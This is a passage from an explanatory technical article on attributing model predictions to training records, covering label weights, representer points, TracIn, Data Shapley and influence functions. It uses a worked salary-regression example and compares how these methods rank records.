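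In their second, harder test, they used 20 regression datasets with 252 to 10,000 records. They ranked the records for each query by the size of their scores, removed the top 0.1% to 2%, retrained the model and measured how far the prediction moved. Removing the records AXIL ranked highest moved the prediction most on 14 datasets, and AXIL was statistically tied with the best method on another four. On the Titanic passenger data, the average change was 14.0 with AXIL, 9.8 with the next best method and 1.3 with randomly chosen records.

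AXIL was significantly better than every competitor on only five of those 14 datasets. Still, its weights identify records that matter for retraining far better than chance, even though they describe a model whose trees do not change.

### Where exact label weights are impossible

The derivation holds only if every step from labels to predictions is linear. Some common variants of boosting have nonlinear steps. If the loss is the absolute error, for example, each tree is fitted only to the signs of the residuals, which are not linear functions of the labels.

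Boosted classifiers that use log-loss, the usual loss for predicting probabilities, already fail at the starting prediction. With $m$ positive labels among $N$ records, it is

$$g_0 = \log\frac{m}{N-m}.$$

Suppose $g_0$ were a weighted sum of the labels, each of which is 0 or 1. Since $g_0$ depends only on the number of positives $m$, all the weights would have to equal some constant $c$, so that $g_0 = cm$. With one positive label, this requires $c = -\log(N-1)$, which is negative for three or more records. With $N-1$ positive labels, it requires $c = \log(N-1)/(N-1)$, which is positive. No single $c$ satisfies both, so a boosted model with one tree has no exact weights. With more trees, exact weights could exist only if the later trees canceled the nonlinearity exactly. A single classification tree or a random forest does not have this problem, because the predicted probability is the proportion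 of positive labels in a leaf, averaged over the trees in the case of a forest.

Geertsema and Lu also give a proof that a broad class of neural networks has no exact label weights. After one training step, a label has changed a parameter inside the network. If the signal then passes through a curved function, the output is no longer linear in the label. In networks built from straight pieces, the label changes two layers whose effects multiply, which produces a squared term. Their definition of the class also requires that later training does not cancel these effects, which means that the final prediction is not a linear function of the label, even allowing for a constant. This assumes nearly the conclusion itself, though the argument still gives a good reason to expect that ordinary networks have no exact label weights.

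One can compute how a network's prediction responds to a small change in each training label, using the same second derivatives as influence functions. But multiplying each of these sensitivities by its label and adding the results generally does not give the prediction.

### Dividing up a network's output

One can split a network's output into shares based on something other than labels. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018) treats everything before the last layer as a fixed procedure that turns an input into a list of features $f$. The last layer multiplies these features by a matrix $\Theta_1$ to produce the pre-activation output, the raw scores that the network later converts into probabilities.

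The method has two conditions. Training must include a penalty $\lambda\lVert\Theta_1\rVert^2$ on the last layer (this λ is a penalty strength, not a learning rate), and it must reach a point where the gradient for that layer is zero. At such a point, the pull of the training records exactly balances the pull of the penalty. Solving this balance for $\Theta_1$ gives the score of a query $q$ as a sum over training records:

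$$\Theta_1 f_q = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, f_i^{\top} f_q, \qquad \alpha_i = -\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\,\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial (\Theta_1 f_i)}.$$

A record has a large share if its features resemble the query's and its loss still has a sizable gradient at the last layer. The share's sign shows whether the record raises or lowers the score. Yeh and colleagues looked at the records with the most negative shares for a photo of an antelope that a network had classified as a deer. Many of these images showed antelopes alongside another animal but were labeled only as the other animal.

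The calculation is fast. For a trained image classifier, it took less than a minute, including refitting the last layer. If the original training had no penalty, the last layer is refitted to imitate the original outputs, and the shares then explain the imitation. In a check, the imitation's outputs agreed almost perfectly with the originals. The calculation also treats the features as fixed, although the training records shaped those too.

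We can apply the formula to the salary line by treating 1 and years of experience as its two features. Adding a small penalty, 0.01 × (a² + b²), to the average squared error changes the prediction for the applicant with five years to 42.35. For squared error, $\alpha_i$ is the residual divided by $\lambda n$. We can also compute label weights for the same penalised line, which gives a second set of shares for the same prediction.

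| Record | Residual | Share from label weights | Representer share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 |
| B | 1.6 | 5.3 | 347 |
| C | 2.3 | 8.4 | 962 |
| D | −7.0 | 9.5 | −4,336 |
| E | 3.7 | 16.2 | 3,052 |
| Total before rounding | | 42.35 | 42.35 |

Both columns add up to the prediction, but D's share is 9.5 in one and below −4,000 in the other. Making the penalty ten times smaller makes the largest representer shares about ten times larger, but changes the prediction by less than 0.2.

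Axioms might seem to be a way of choosing between such scores. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample Based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, define the *efficiency axiom* for a score $\phi$ as

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi(f, x_i \to x) = f(x).$$

The scores of all training records must add up to the prediction for the query $x$. There are five other axioms, one of which requires that a record with no effect on its own prediction has no effect on any other prediction. A score provably satisfies these five if and only if it has the form $\alpha_i K(x_i, x)$. The factor $\alpha_i$ depends on the training record and stays the same for every query, and the kernel $K$ measures the similarity between record and query.

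Representer points have this form, and so do the label-weight shares of the penalised line, with the label itself as $\alpha_i$. Both columns therefore satisfy all six axioms, so the axioms give no basis for choosing between them. Tsai and colleagues let the user choose the kernel, and therefore what the shares mean. If no weighted sum of the chosen similarities reproduces the model, the shares can add up to the prediction only approximately, so efficiency does not hold exactly.

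### Building the parts into the model

All the methods so far divide the output of a model that nobody designed for the purpose. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, build the division into the model. Their architecture, PRISM, is a language model that works as usual up to the last layer, where it has a list of numbers $z$ that represents the text so far. PRISM compares $z$ with a bank of learned vectors called prototypes, keeps the few most similar ones, and writes $z$ as their weighted sum plus a remainder $r$. The scores for all possible next words are then

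$$Wz = Wr + \sum_i a_i\,W p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is a prototype, $a_i \ge 0$ is its similarity to $z$ (zero for all but the selected prototypes), and $W$ is the usual output matrix.

This sum is always exact because the remainder is defined as whatever the prototypes don't account for, so the size of the remainder needs checking. Ley and colleagues trained a model with 124 million parameters on simple children's stories, and its prototypes supplied 94% of the support for the correct next word. Prototypes added to an already trained model supplied only 60% to 72%.

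In one example, the text says a broken thing can be fixed "with a little". One prototype mainly supports "bit", another supports practical words such as "help" and "work", and a third "love" and "care".

These shares belong to prototypes, so linking them to training records takes a further step. During training, extra loss terms pull each prototype towards real pieces of text and each piece of text towards a prototype. On a scale where 1 means that the prototypes closely match real text, these terms raised the score from 0.18 to 0.99 and increased the prediction loss by less than 1%. A reader can then look up the training passages closest to an active prototype. Those passages resemble the prototype but did not necessarily create it, because many other records also shaped it during training. The sum therefore still doesn't show how much of a word's score comes from any one passage.

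Models of this design with up to 1.6 billion parameters were more accurate than comparable ordinary models or at most 2.5 percentage points less accurate on average. Ley and colleagues also use the prototypes to compute a form of influence function, which they report is about 500 times faster than existing methods with the same memory.

### Dividing up the training run

A model improves in small steps, so one can also record which training example the model was using each time its loss on the query changed. This is the idea of TracIn, which Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced. If each step uses one record, the ideal score of record $z$ for query $z'$ is

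$$\sum_{t:\,z_t = z} \big[\ell(w_t, z') - \ell(w_{t+1}, z')\big],$$

where $w_t$ are the parameters before step $t$ and $\ell$ is the loss. Suppose the query's loss starts at 10, a step on record A lowers it to 6, a step on B raises it to 7, and a second step on A lowers it to 4. A's score is 4 + 3 = 7 and B's is −1. They add up to 6, the total fall in loss.

The order of the training steps affects the shares. If two records are identical, the one the model sees first may get most of the credit, because there is less left to learn when the model reaches the second.

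The ideal version requires knowing the query during training, and real training uses batches of many records at once. TracIn therefore approximates each change with gradients. For a batch $B_t$ of $b$ records and a learning rate $\eta_t$, the score becomes

$$\sum_{t:\,z \in B_t} \frac{\eta_t}{b}\,\nabla\ell(w_t, z')\cdot\nabla\ell(w_t, z).$$

For example, at the fitted salary line, D's gradient is (14, 84) and E's is (−8, −64). The two records pull the line in opposite directions, so the dot product of their gradients is negative, at −5,488. A step on E alone with a learning rate of 0.0001 would therefore raise the loss on D by about 0.55.

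A version that needs less computation uses only a few saved copies of the model, called checkpoints. At each checkpoint, it needs a gradient for every record and one for the query. The scores no longer add up exactly to the fall in loss. On a small network for recognising handwritten digits, the gradient approximation for whole training steps had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes in loss, but this figure excludes the error added by using checkpoints.

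### Dividing up a dataset's value

Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, start from a practical question about payment. If a company trains a model on many people's data, how much of the model's performance should it credit to each person? They use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what a group has earned together. Let $U(S)$ be the performance of a model trained on a subset $S$ of the data $D$. The value of record $z$ among $N$ records is

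$$\phi_z = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\binom{N-1}{k-1}^{-1}\sum_{\substack{S \subseteq D\setminus\{z\} \\ |S| = k-1}}\big[U(S\cup\{z\}) - U(S)\big].$$

The term in brackets is the marginal contribution of $z$, the improvement from adding it to $S$. The formula averages this contribution over all subsets of each size, then over the sizes. This is the same as adding the records one by one in every possible order and averaging the improvement from adding $z$. The values of all the records add up to $U(D) - U(\emptyset)$, the full model's gain over a model with no data.

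Suppose a model is right 50% of the time with no training data and 80% of the time after training on either or both of two identical records. Removing one record while keeping the other changes nothing, so each record's removal effect is zero. The Shapley calculation adds the records one at a time and averages each record's contribution over both orders. The first record added contributes 30 percentage points and the second contributes none, so each record's share is 15 points, and the two shares add up to the whole gain.

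The Shapley value is the only way to divide the exact total among the records so that a useless record gets nothing, interchangeable records get equal values, and a record's value under a sum of performance scores is the sum of its values under each score. It is unique only for a given $U$. Switching from accuracy to loss can change the values, and so can switching the training algorithm.

Exact computation requires training on every subset, which for 30 records means more than a billion models. Ghorbani and Zou instead sample random orders, add the records one at a time, and skip the rest of an order once performance is close to that of the full dataset. *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation* (2022) gives a sufficient number of orders for estimating one record's value without skipping:

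$$m \ge \frac{r^2\log(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $r$ is the range of the record's marginal contributions, ε is the allowed error, and δ is the chance of exceeding it. For a range of 1, an error of 0.01 and a 5% chance of exceeding it, this is about 18,400 orders. Each order can require training one model per record.

Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, avoid retraining by applying the Shapley formula to each step of a single run. Their In-Run Data Shapley asks how the loss on a query would change if the step used only some of the records in the batch. To a first approximation, each record contributes independently, and its value for one step is

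$$\phi_z^{(t)} = -\eta_t\,\nabla\ell(w_t, z')\cdot\nabla\ell(w_t, z).$$

The learning rate here includes the division by the batch size. The formula is TracIn's gradient score with the sign reversed, because it measures the change in loss and TracIn measures the reduction. A helpful record therefore has a negative value in this formula, but Wang and colleagues treat helpful records as positive in their experiments. The sum of the values over records and steps approximates the total change in the query's loss.

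A second-order version adds the term

$$\frac{\eta_t^2}{2}\,\nabla\ell(w_t, z)^{\top} H_t \sum_{z_j \in B_t}\nabla\ell(w_t, z_j),$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the query's loss. This term accounts for overlap within a batch, so that similar records share the credit. On GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the first-order approximation of a step's effect was usually off by less than 10% and the second-order one by less than 4%.

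Computing a separate gradient for every record would make training many times slower. In-Run Data Shapley avoids this by using the layer inputs and error signals that training already computes. A record's gradient for a layer is the outer product of the layer's input $a$ and an error signal $s$, so the dot product of two such gradients is $(a_1\cdot a_2)(s_1\cdot s_2)$. For a layer with a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs, this replaces a dot product of million-entry vectors with two dot products of thousand-entry vectors. The first-order version runs at nearly the speed of ordinary training and the second-order version takes about twice as long, but both need the query before training starts.

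In-Run Data Shapley takes less computation than retraining, but it measures something different. For each training step, it considers the effect of changing the records used in that step, starting from the parameters that the full run had reached. It doesn't measure how leaving out a record would alter all the later steps, which retraining does.

The formulas also assume plain gradient descent, but most large models are trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's update using past gradients. Wang and colleagues used the plain formula as an approximation for Adam. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that this can be inaccurate. Within a single Adam run, the plain formula's estimates had a correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects of records on individual steps. A corrected formula, which replaces the record's gradient with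 its Adam update, reached a correlation above 0.99. It treats the optimiser's memory of past gradients as fixed within a step to keep the shares additive. With a fast approximation of the corrected formula, GPT-2 trained at 95% of normal speed.

Ding and colleagues also give a much lower correlation of about 0.11, but it compares scores from separate runs with the two optimisers, so random differences between runs could explain part of the gap. The correlation of 0.84 is a better guide to the error from using the wrong formula on a given run.

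### When percentages mislead

Contributions can be expressed as percentages of the prediction, but the percentages depend on which salary counts as zero. In the original salary model, which measures salaries from zero, E contributes 16.2 of the predicted 42.5, or 38%. If we measure salaries from their average of 40 instead, the model and its label weights stay the same, but the prediction becomes 2.5 above average and the contributions of A to E become −1.0, −0.6, 0.4, −0.5 and 4.2. E's share is then 168%, and A's share, which was positive before, is −40%.

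Percentages become unstable when positive and negative shares nearly cancel. For an applicant with 4.1 years of experience, the prediction is 0.25 above average. E's contribution falls from 4.2 to 2.94, but its percentage rises from 168% to 1,176% because the total shrinks much more. At exactly four years, the total is zero and the percentages are undefined. The representer shares of the penalised line have the same problem without any change of baseline. They add up to an ordinary salary prediction, but E's share is about 7,200% of it.

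Leaving out the negative shares produces percentages that look normal but describe only the positive shares rather than the whole prediction. Suppose three sources have shares of 60, 50 and −100, for a total of 10. Without the negative source, the other two appear to supply 55% and 45%, and the reader can't see that the third cancelled most of their contribution.

Wang and colleagues report which parts of a large text collection helped GPT-2 with a mathematical text. They compute each domain's percentage after excluding domains with a negative total. Scientific papers from ArXiv have by far the largest share, which is plausible, but that share is a percentage of the helpful domains' combined value, not of the model's actual improvement. General web pages contribute positively at first, then negatively, and later close to zero, so they drop out of the calculation during training.

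The contribution ratio divides by the sum of absolute values. This would keep the third source in the example but show its share as 48%, without a minus sign. Showing the signed amounts next to their total avoids both problems.

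## Influence functions: estimating the effect of removing a record

Shares describe the model as it stands. Influence functions instead estimate removal effects without refitting.

Deleting a record amounts to lowering its weight in the training loss to zero. The influence function measures how fast the prediction changes as the weight starts to fall, and the effect of deletion is estimated by extending that rate until the weight reaches zero. The estimate is accurate when the prediction changes nearly linearly with the weight.

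### Deriving the formula

Let $\ell_j(\theta)$ be the loss on record $j$ with parameters $\theta$, and let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters that minimise the average loss over all $n$ records. Now give record $i$ a small extra weight ε. The best parameters become $\hat\theta(\varepsilon)$, which minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ell_j(\theta) + \varepsilon\,\ell_i(\theta).$$

The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every small ε

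$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\nabla\ell_j(\hat\theta(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon\,\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta(\varepsilon)) = 0.$$

The left side stays at zero as ε changes, so its derivative with respect to ε is also zero. Raising ε moves the parameters, which changes all the gradients, and it also adds more of record $i$'s own gradient. At ε = 0 these two effects must cancel:

$$H_{\hat\theta}\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta) = 0, \qquad H_{\hat\theta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\nabla^2\ell_j(\hat\theta).$$

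$H_{\hat\theta}$ is the Hessian of the average training loss (not the hat matrix, which is also written $H$). It describes how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters change. If it has an inverse, the parameters change at the rate $-H_{\hat\theta}^{-1}\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta)$.

Each record starts with a weight of 1/n, so deleting record $i$ means setting ε = −1/n. This gives the estimated change in the parameters:

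$$\hat\theta_{-i} - \hat\theta \approx \frac{1}{n}H_{\hat\theta}^{-1}\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta).$$

By the chain rule, the estimated change in the prediction for a query is

$$f_{-i}(x_q) - f(x_q) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(x_q)^{\top} H_{\hat\theta}^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta).$$

A positive score means that deleting the record would raise the prediction, the same sign convention as for the removal effect. Replacing $f$ with the loss on a query gives the effect on that loss instead. A positive score then means that deletion would raise the loss, so the record was helping. Koh and Liang report the derivative for adding weight, without the factor 1/n. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that using the derivative for adding weight reverses the sign.

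### What each factor does

For the salary line, the Hessian has the rows (2, 8) and (8, 48), and employee D's gradient is (14, 84). Multiplying this gradient by the inverse Hessian and dividing by 5 gives (0, 0.35), the estimated changes in the intercept and slope if D is removed. The intercept would stay at 30, and the slope would rise from 2.5 to 2.85. The query gradient for the applicant with five years of experience is (1, 5), so the predicted salary would rise by an estimated 5 × 0.35 = 1.75.

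The record's gradient measures how much the model's loss on that record changes as the parameters change. The fitted line passes through Employee A's point, so A's gradient is zero, and so is A's influence on every query. For a classifier that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s, Koh and Liang computed influence without the part of the gradient that depends on how badly the model fits the record. The resulting scores were far too high for many training images.

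The inverse Hessian accounts for the other records, which constrain some changes to the parameters more than others. Suppose the query is an applicant with no experience, with gradient (1, 0), and the record to delete is employee E, with gradient (−8, −64). Without the Hessian, the score for deleting E is −8/5 = −1.6, which suggests a lower prediction. With the Hessian, it is +0.8. Refitting without E raises the prediction from 30 to 32, so only the score with the Hessian has the right sign. Deleting E makes the line flatter, which raises its left end, and a plain product of gradients doesn't account for this. Koh and Liang saw the same error on the digits. Without the Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a test image of a 7, although many of them hurt.

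The query gradient measures how sensitive the prediction is to each parameter. Deleting D changes only the slope, so it doesn't change the prediction for the applicant with no experience.

### Leverage and the exact effect for a line

For least squares, a record's gradient is $-2e_ix_i$, where $e_i$ is its residual and $x_i$ contains its inputs and a 1 for the intercept. The Hessian is $2X^{\top}X/n$. Substituting both into the formula gives an estimated change in the coefficients of $-(X^{\top}X)^{-1}x_ie_i$. The exact change is

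$$\hat\beta_{-i} - \hat\beta = -\frac{(X^{\top}X)^{-1}x_i\,e_i}{1-h_{ii}}.$$

The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) proves this by noting that deletion changes $X^{\top}X$ to $X^{\top}X - x_ix_i^{\top}$, whose inverse has a simple form:

$$(X^{\top}X - x_ix_i^{\top})^{-1} = (X^{\top}X)^{-1} + \frac{(X^{\top}X)^{-1}x_ix_i^{\top}(X^{\top}X)^{-1}}{1-h_{ii}}.$$

A single fit therefore gives the exact effect of deleting any one record. Statisticians call this change in the coefficients DFBETA, short for "difference in betas". Cui (2026), in *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation*, traces the name to a 1980 book by Belsley and colleagues. Some authors define it with the opposite sign.

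The record's *leverage*, $h_{ii}$, is its entry on the diagonal of the hat matrix, which is the weight of the record's label in its own prediction. Leverage depends only on the inputs and is high for records far from the centre of the data. It lies between 0 and 1, and the leverages of all records add up to the number of parameters if no input column is redundant.

The influence function leaves out the division by $1-h_{ii}$ because it uses the curvature of the full dataset, including the record being removed. This makes every non-zero estimate too small in magnitude, and the error grows with leverage.

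| Record | Leverage | Residual | Estimated change for the applicant with five years | Exact change | Cook's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | +1 | −0.15 | −0.21 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.2 | +2 | −0.40 | −0.50 | 0.03 |
| D | 0.3 | −7 | +1.75 | +2.50 | 0.64 |
| E | 0.6 | +4 | −1.20 | −3.00 | 1.29 |

The error changes the ranking. The influence function puts D first, but deleting E has the larger effect.

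The influence function underestimates the effect of removing E because E has pulled the line towards itself, so its residual of 4 understates how unusual its salary is. The line fitted without E predicts 44 for eight years of experience, 10 below E's salary. This larger residual equals 4/(1 − 0.6). The exact removal effect is minus E's label weight times the larger residual, or −0.30 × 10 = −3.0. The influence function uses the ordinary residual and gives −0.30 × 4 = −1.2. Geertsema and Geertsema (2026), in *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals*, prove a similar result for a much wider class of models than lines. For several common losses, including squared error and logistic loss, a record's influence equals the sensitivity of the query's prediction to the record's label, times the record's residual.

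The straight-line assumption works well for small changes in weight but less well for large ones. Removing a tenth of D's weight raises the applicant's prediction by 0.180, against an estimate of 0.175. Removing half the weight raises the prediction by 1.03, against an estimate of 0.88, and removing all of it raises the prediction by 2.50, against an estimate of 1.75.

The worst case matters when checking a table for discrimination. Suppose the table has a gender column and only one woman. Her salary alone determines the column's coefficient, so the model fits her salary perfectly. Her leverage is 1 and her residual is 0, so the influence function gives her a score of zero for every query, including that coefficient. With two women, each has a leverage of at least 0.5, so the influence function gives at most half the true effect of deleting either of them.

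Cook's distance, in the last column of the table, also depends on leverage. Covert and Lee (2022), in *Instance explanations*, a set of lecture slides, give two equivalent forms:

$$D_i = \frac{\sum_j (\hat y_j - \hat y_{j,-i})^2}{d\,s^2} = \frac{e_i^2}{d\,s^2}\cdot\frac{h_{ii}}{(1-h_{ii})^2}.$$

Here $\hat y_{j,-i}$ is the prediction for record $j$ after deleting record $i$, $d$ is the number of parameters, and $s^2$ is the sum of squared residuals divided by $n-d$. E's distance is twice D's, even though D's residual is much larger.

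Exact deletion effects can still mislead when there are several outliers. *Adaptive Influence Diagnostics in High-Dimensional Regression* (Soale and Lukman, 2025) describes *masking*, in which neighbouring outliers hide an influential record, and *swamping*, in which they make a normal record look influential. In its simulation of 100 records, including five outliers, Cook's distance missed one outlier when the inputs were independent and flagged more of the normal records when the inputs were correlated.

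### Correcting for leverage in larger models

The average leverage is the number of parameters divided by the number of records, so influence functions should understate removal effects when a model has many parameters per record. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, confirm this for logistic regression, a linear model for probabilities. They removed sets of 0.1% to 5% of the training records from five datasets of images, emails and sounds, and refitted the model each time. Influence functions typically underestimated the change. Dividing each record's score by $1-h_i$, where $h_i$ is a version of leverage suited to logistic regression, gave estimates close to the refits with almost no extra computation.

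The correction mattered little when records far outnumbered parameters or when a strong penalty kept the parameters small. It also doesn't solve the problem of duplicates. If the salary table contains a hundred copies of each row, each copy of D has a leverage of only 0.003, and the corrected scores for all hundred add up to about 1,755 dollars instead of the true 2,500. Rubinstein and Hopkins's accuracy guarantee assumes that different records affect the model in nearly unrelated ways, but copies affect it in identical ways.

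Having many parameters also makes a record's influence depend more on the other records. According to Cui, influence settles into a fixed function of the record itself when records far outnumber inputs, but depends on all the records when the two numbers are comparable. In Cui's simulations of a classifier with two records per input, most records had low to moderate influence, and a quickly thinning tail had much more.

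### Koh and Liang's comparison with retraining

To test influence functions against real deletions, Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on 55,000 images of handwritten digits and picked a test image that the model misclassified. They took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on the test image's loss and retrained the model without each one in turn. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. Logistic regression suits the theory because its penalised loss has a single minimum, which training reached.

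They then used a small convolutional network (a neural network for images) with 2,616 parameters, which had not finished training after 500,000 steps. Its Hessian had negative eigenvalues, so they added a constant to the diagonal, a fix called *damping*. The predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.86 over the 100 most influential images.

The test behind that figure was easier than retraining from scratch, so the figure is weaker evidence that influence functions work for neural networks in general than readers often assume. After each deletion, Koh and Liang continued training from the already trained parameters for another 30,000 steps, which leaves out most of the variation between independent training runs. The correlation can also be high when the estimates are the wrong size.

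A third test used a support vector machine, a classifier whose loss has a sharp corner where the second derivative does not exist. The formula greatly overestimated the effects of deletion. When Koh and Liang slightly rounded the corner for the influence calculation but kept the trained parameters, the correlation between the estimated effects and those measured by retraining was 0.95.

### Three assumptions that neural networks break

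The derivation assumes that the loss has a unique minimum, that training has reached it, and that the Hessian is invertible there. All three assumptions usually fail for neural networks.

A network can fit its training data equally well with many different sets of parameters, so no single set is the best one without record $i$. Training also usually stops early, to save computing or avoid overfitting. The gradients then do not add up to zero, so the equation at the start of the derivation does not hold.

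The Hessian has no inverse if some change to the parameters does not change the loss. This can happen even when fitting a line: if the salary table listed experience in both years and months, one coefficient could rise and the other fall without changing any prediction. Neural networks have many such changes. Damping makes the calculation possible, but it also changes the estimated influence.

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) compared influence estimates for a small convolutional network with the results of retraining. When training included weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, the rank correlation between the two for the most influential records ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image. Without weight decay, the estimates were poor for all the test images. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023) argues that the retraining procedure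 used in such comparisons is invalid for most uses of deep learning.

### Accurate answers to a different question

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) investigated why influence estimates differ from the results of retraining. They started from full retraining without a record and changed one thing at a time until they arrived at the usual influence estimate.

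They began by retraining from the fitted parameters instead of the original random ones, which can lead to a different minimum. Next they added a penalty for moving away from the fitted parameters, because damping has the same effect. If a half-trained network trains for longer without a record, most of the change comes from the extra training. To remove that effect, they then replaced the training loss with a measure of how far the new predictions depart from the fitted model's predictions. The last two changes are the straight-line approximation and the shortcuts that make the inverse Hessian practical to compute.

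The first three changes accounted for most of the disagreement in tasks from regression to language modelling. For logistic regression, all five were small.

After the first three changes, the target is no longer retraining. Bae and colleagues call it the *proximal Bregman response function*. It consists of the parameters that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} D_j\big(f_\theta(x_j), f_{\hat\theta}(x_j)\big) - \frac{1}{n}\,\ell_i(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2,$$

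where $\hat\theta$ now stands for the parameters at which training stopped. The first term penalises changes to the model's predictions. For squared error, $D_j$ is simply the squared difference between the new and old predictions. The second term rewards a higher loss on record $i$, and the third keeps the parameters close to where they were. So the question becomes how the current model would change if it had to fit record $i$ less well while otherwise staying as it is. For the salary line without the third term, the answer is exactly the same as refitting without the record. For a neural network it can be very different.

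Bae and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and deleted random training records one at a time. They compared influence estimates of the resulting change in test loss with three alternatives.

| Network | Correlation with retraining from scratch | With retraining from the fitted parameters | With the new target | Rank correlation with the new target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
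| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

The estimates had almost no consistent relation to retraining but tracked the new target well. The last column is less reassuring for anyone who wants to read the ten most influential records, since that depends on the ranking. For LeNet, a few large effects seem to produce most of the 0.93 correlation, while the ranking is only moderately accurate.

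The new target has become standard for large models. Roger Grosse's team adopted it in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). *Steering by Influence* (2026) even calls the damped formula an exact influence for this target. That is correct for an infinitesimal change in a record's weight, but extrapolating linearly to a full deletion still introduces error.

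Bae and colleagues argue that most uses of influence functions, such as finding mislabelled records, never needed exact retraining. This is plausible for choosing which records to read, but it does not help someone who plans to delete a record, retrain the network and rely on the predicted result. The target also depends on the damping strength λ, which the user chooses. With very strong damping, the inverse matrix scales every score by nearly the same constant, so the scores rank records by the plain product of gradients, which gave the wrong sign for employee E.

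### When retraining is random

Influence estimates may also match retraining poorly because training runs vary randomly. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue for predicting how deleting a record changes the distribution of models that training might produce.

A record's *distributional influence* is the difference between the distribution of an output after training with the record and its distribution after training without it. The difference in means is the averaged removal effect used in earlier work. One can also compare the variances, or use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution would have to shift and reshape to become the other.

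Ranking records by these measures can identify different ones as most important. In a small regression task, deleting one training point changed the average prediction most. Deleting its neighbour changed the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. A ranking by average effect would miss the neighbour, although the model's reliability depends on it. On handwritten digits, Mlodozeniec and colleagues used influence functions to find training images whose removal would change the variance a lot but the mean only a little, and retraining confirmed the prediction.

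They describe single deletions as "not broken, just noisy". Suppose deleting a record changes the average prediction by 0.1, and predictions from repeated runs have a standard deviation of 1. Even with 800 independent runs with the record and 800 without it, the standard error of the difference is 0.05, half the size of the effect. An influence function could therefore predict the average effect perfectly and still correlate poorly with results from single retrained models.

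This explanation competes with Bae and colleagues' explanation of the same evidence. Averaging over many runs should bring retraining and influence estimates together if noise is the main problem, but leave a gap if influence functions estimate something other than the effect of retraining. Bae and colleagues retrained only once for each deleted record, starting from the original initial parameters, so their low correlations with retraining don't show which explanation is right. Their close match with the new target does show that the formula computes a well-defined quantity.

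Mlodozeniec and colleagues also give a justification that does not require a unique minimum. They start from *unrolled differentiation*, which tracks, step by step through a training run, how a slightly lower weight on one record would have changed the parameters. They prove that, for a run that settles into a local minimum, this sensitivity converges to the influence function plus a part along directions in which the loss is flat. The proof assumes that step sizes shrink suitably over time, that the run converges fast enough, and that the record's gradient does not point in a flat direction. In a test on predicting concrete strength, the correlation between the two methods reached about 90% late in training, and the flat directions hardly affected the predictions.

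The result suggests training several networks on the full data, shifting each one by its own influence estimate for a record, and comparing the shifted networks with the originals. The same networks can be used for every record, so estimating the effect of a deletion requires no new training. However, the theorem applies to the end of a long training run and gives no bound on the error for a network whose training stopped early.

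### A heuristic with a target

Influence scores are less heuristic than the contribution ratio, which does not predict anything and so cannot be tested. An influence score estimates the effect of removing a record, so someone can check it by retraining the model without that record.

How far one can trust a score without that check depends on the model. For a least-squares line, leverage gives the exact error. For logistic regression, a similar correction removes most of the error. Neural networks have no comparable formula, and with damping, the score may estimate something other than the effect of removal. Checking whether high-scoring records are relevant to the query requires separate tests.

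## Why shares and influence rank records differently

The contribution ratio, additive shares and removal effects can rank records differently even in a model with two parameters. Suppose a company's table lists the bonuses of six employees in thousands of dollars. One rule applies to employees who work nights and another to employees who supervise someone. Each rule has a strength of 1 when it applies and 0 otherwise. A least-squares fit without an intercept gives the two rules coefficients of 3 and 4, so the model predicts a bonus of 3 for night work alone, 4 for supervising alone and 7 for both. The query is a new employee who works nights and supervises nobody, so the prediction is 3.

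| Record | Works nights | Supervises | Bonus (label) | Residual | Contribution ratio of the night rule | Share of the prediction | Removal effect | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1.00 | 0.55 (18%) | +0.375 | +0.273 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1.00 | 0.55 (18%) | +0.375 | +0.273 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 5 | +2 | 1.00 | 1.36 (45%) | −0.75 | −0.545 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | −0.36 (−12%) | 0 | 0 |
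| E | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | −0.36 (−12%) | 0 | 0 |
| F | 1 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 0.43 | 1.27 (42%) | 0 | 0 |

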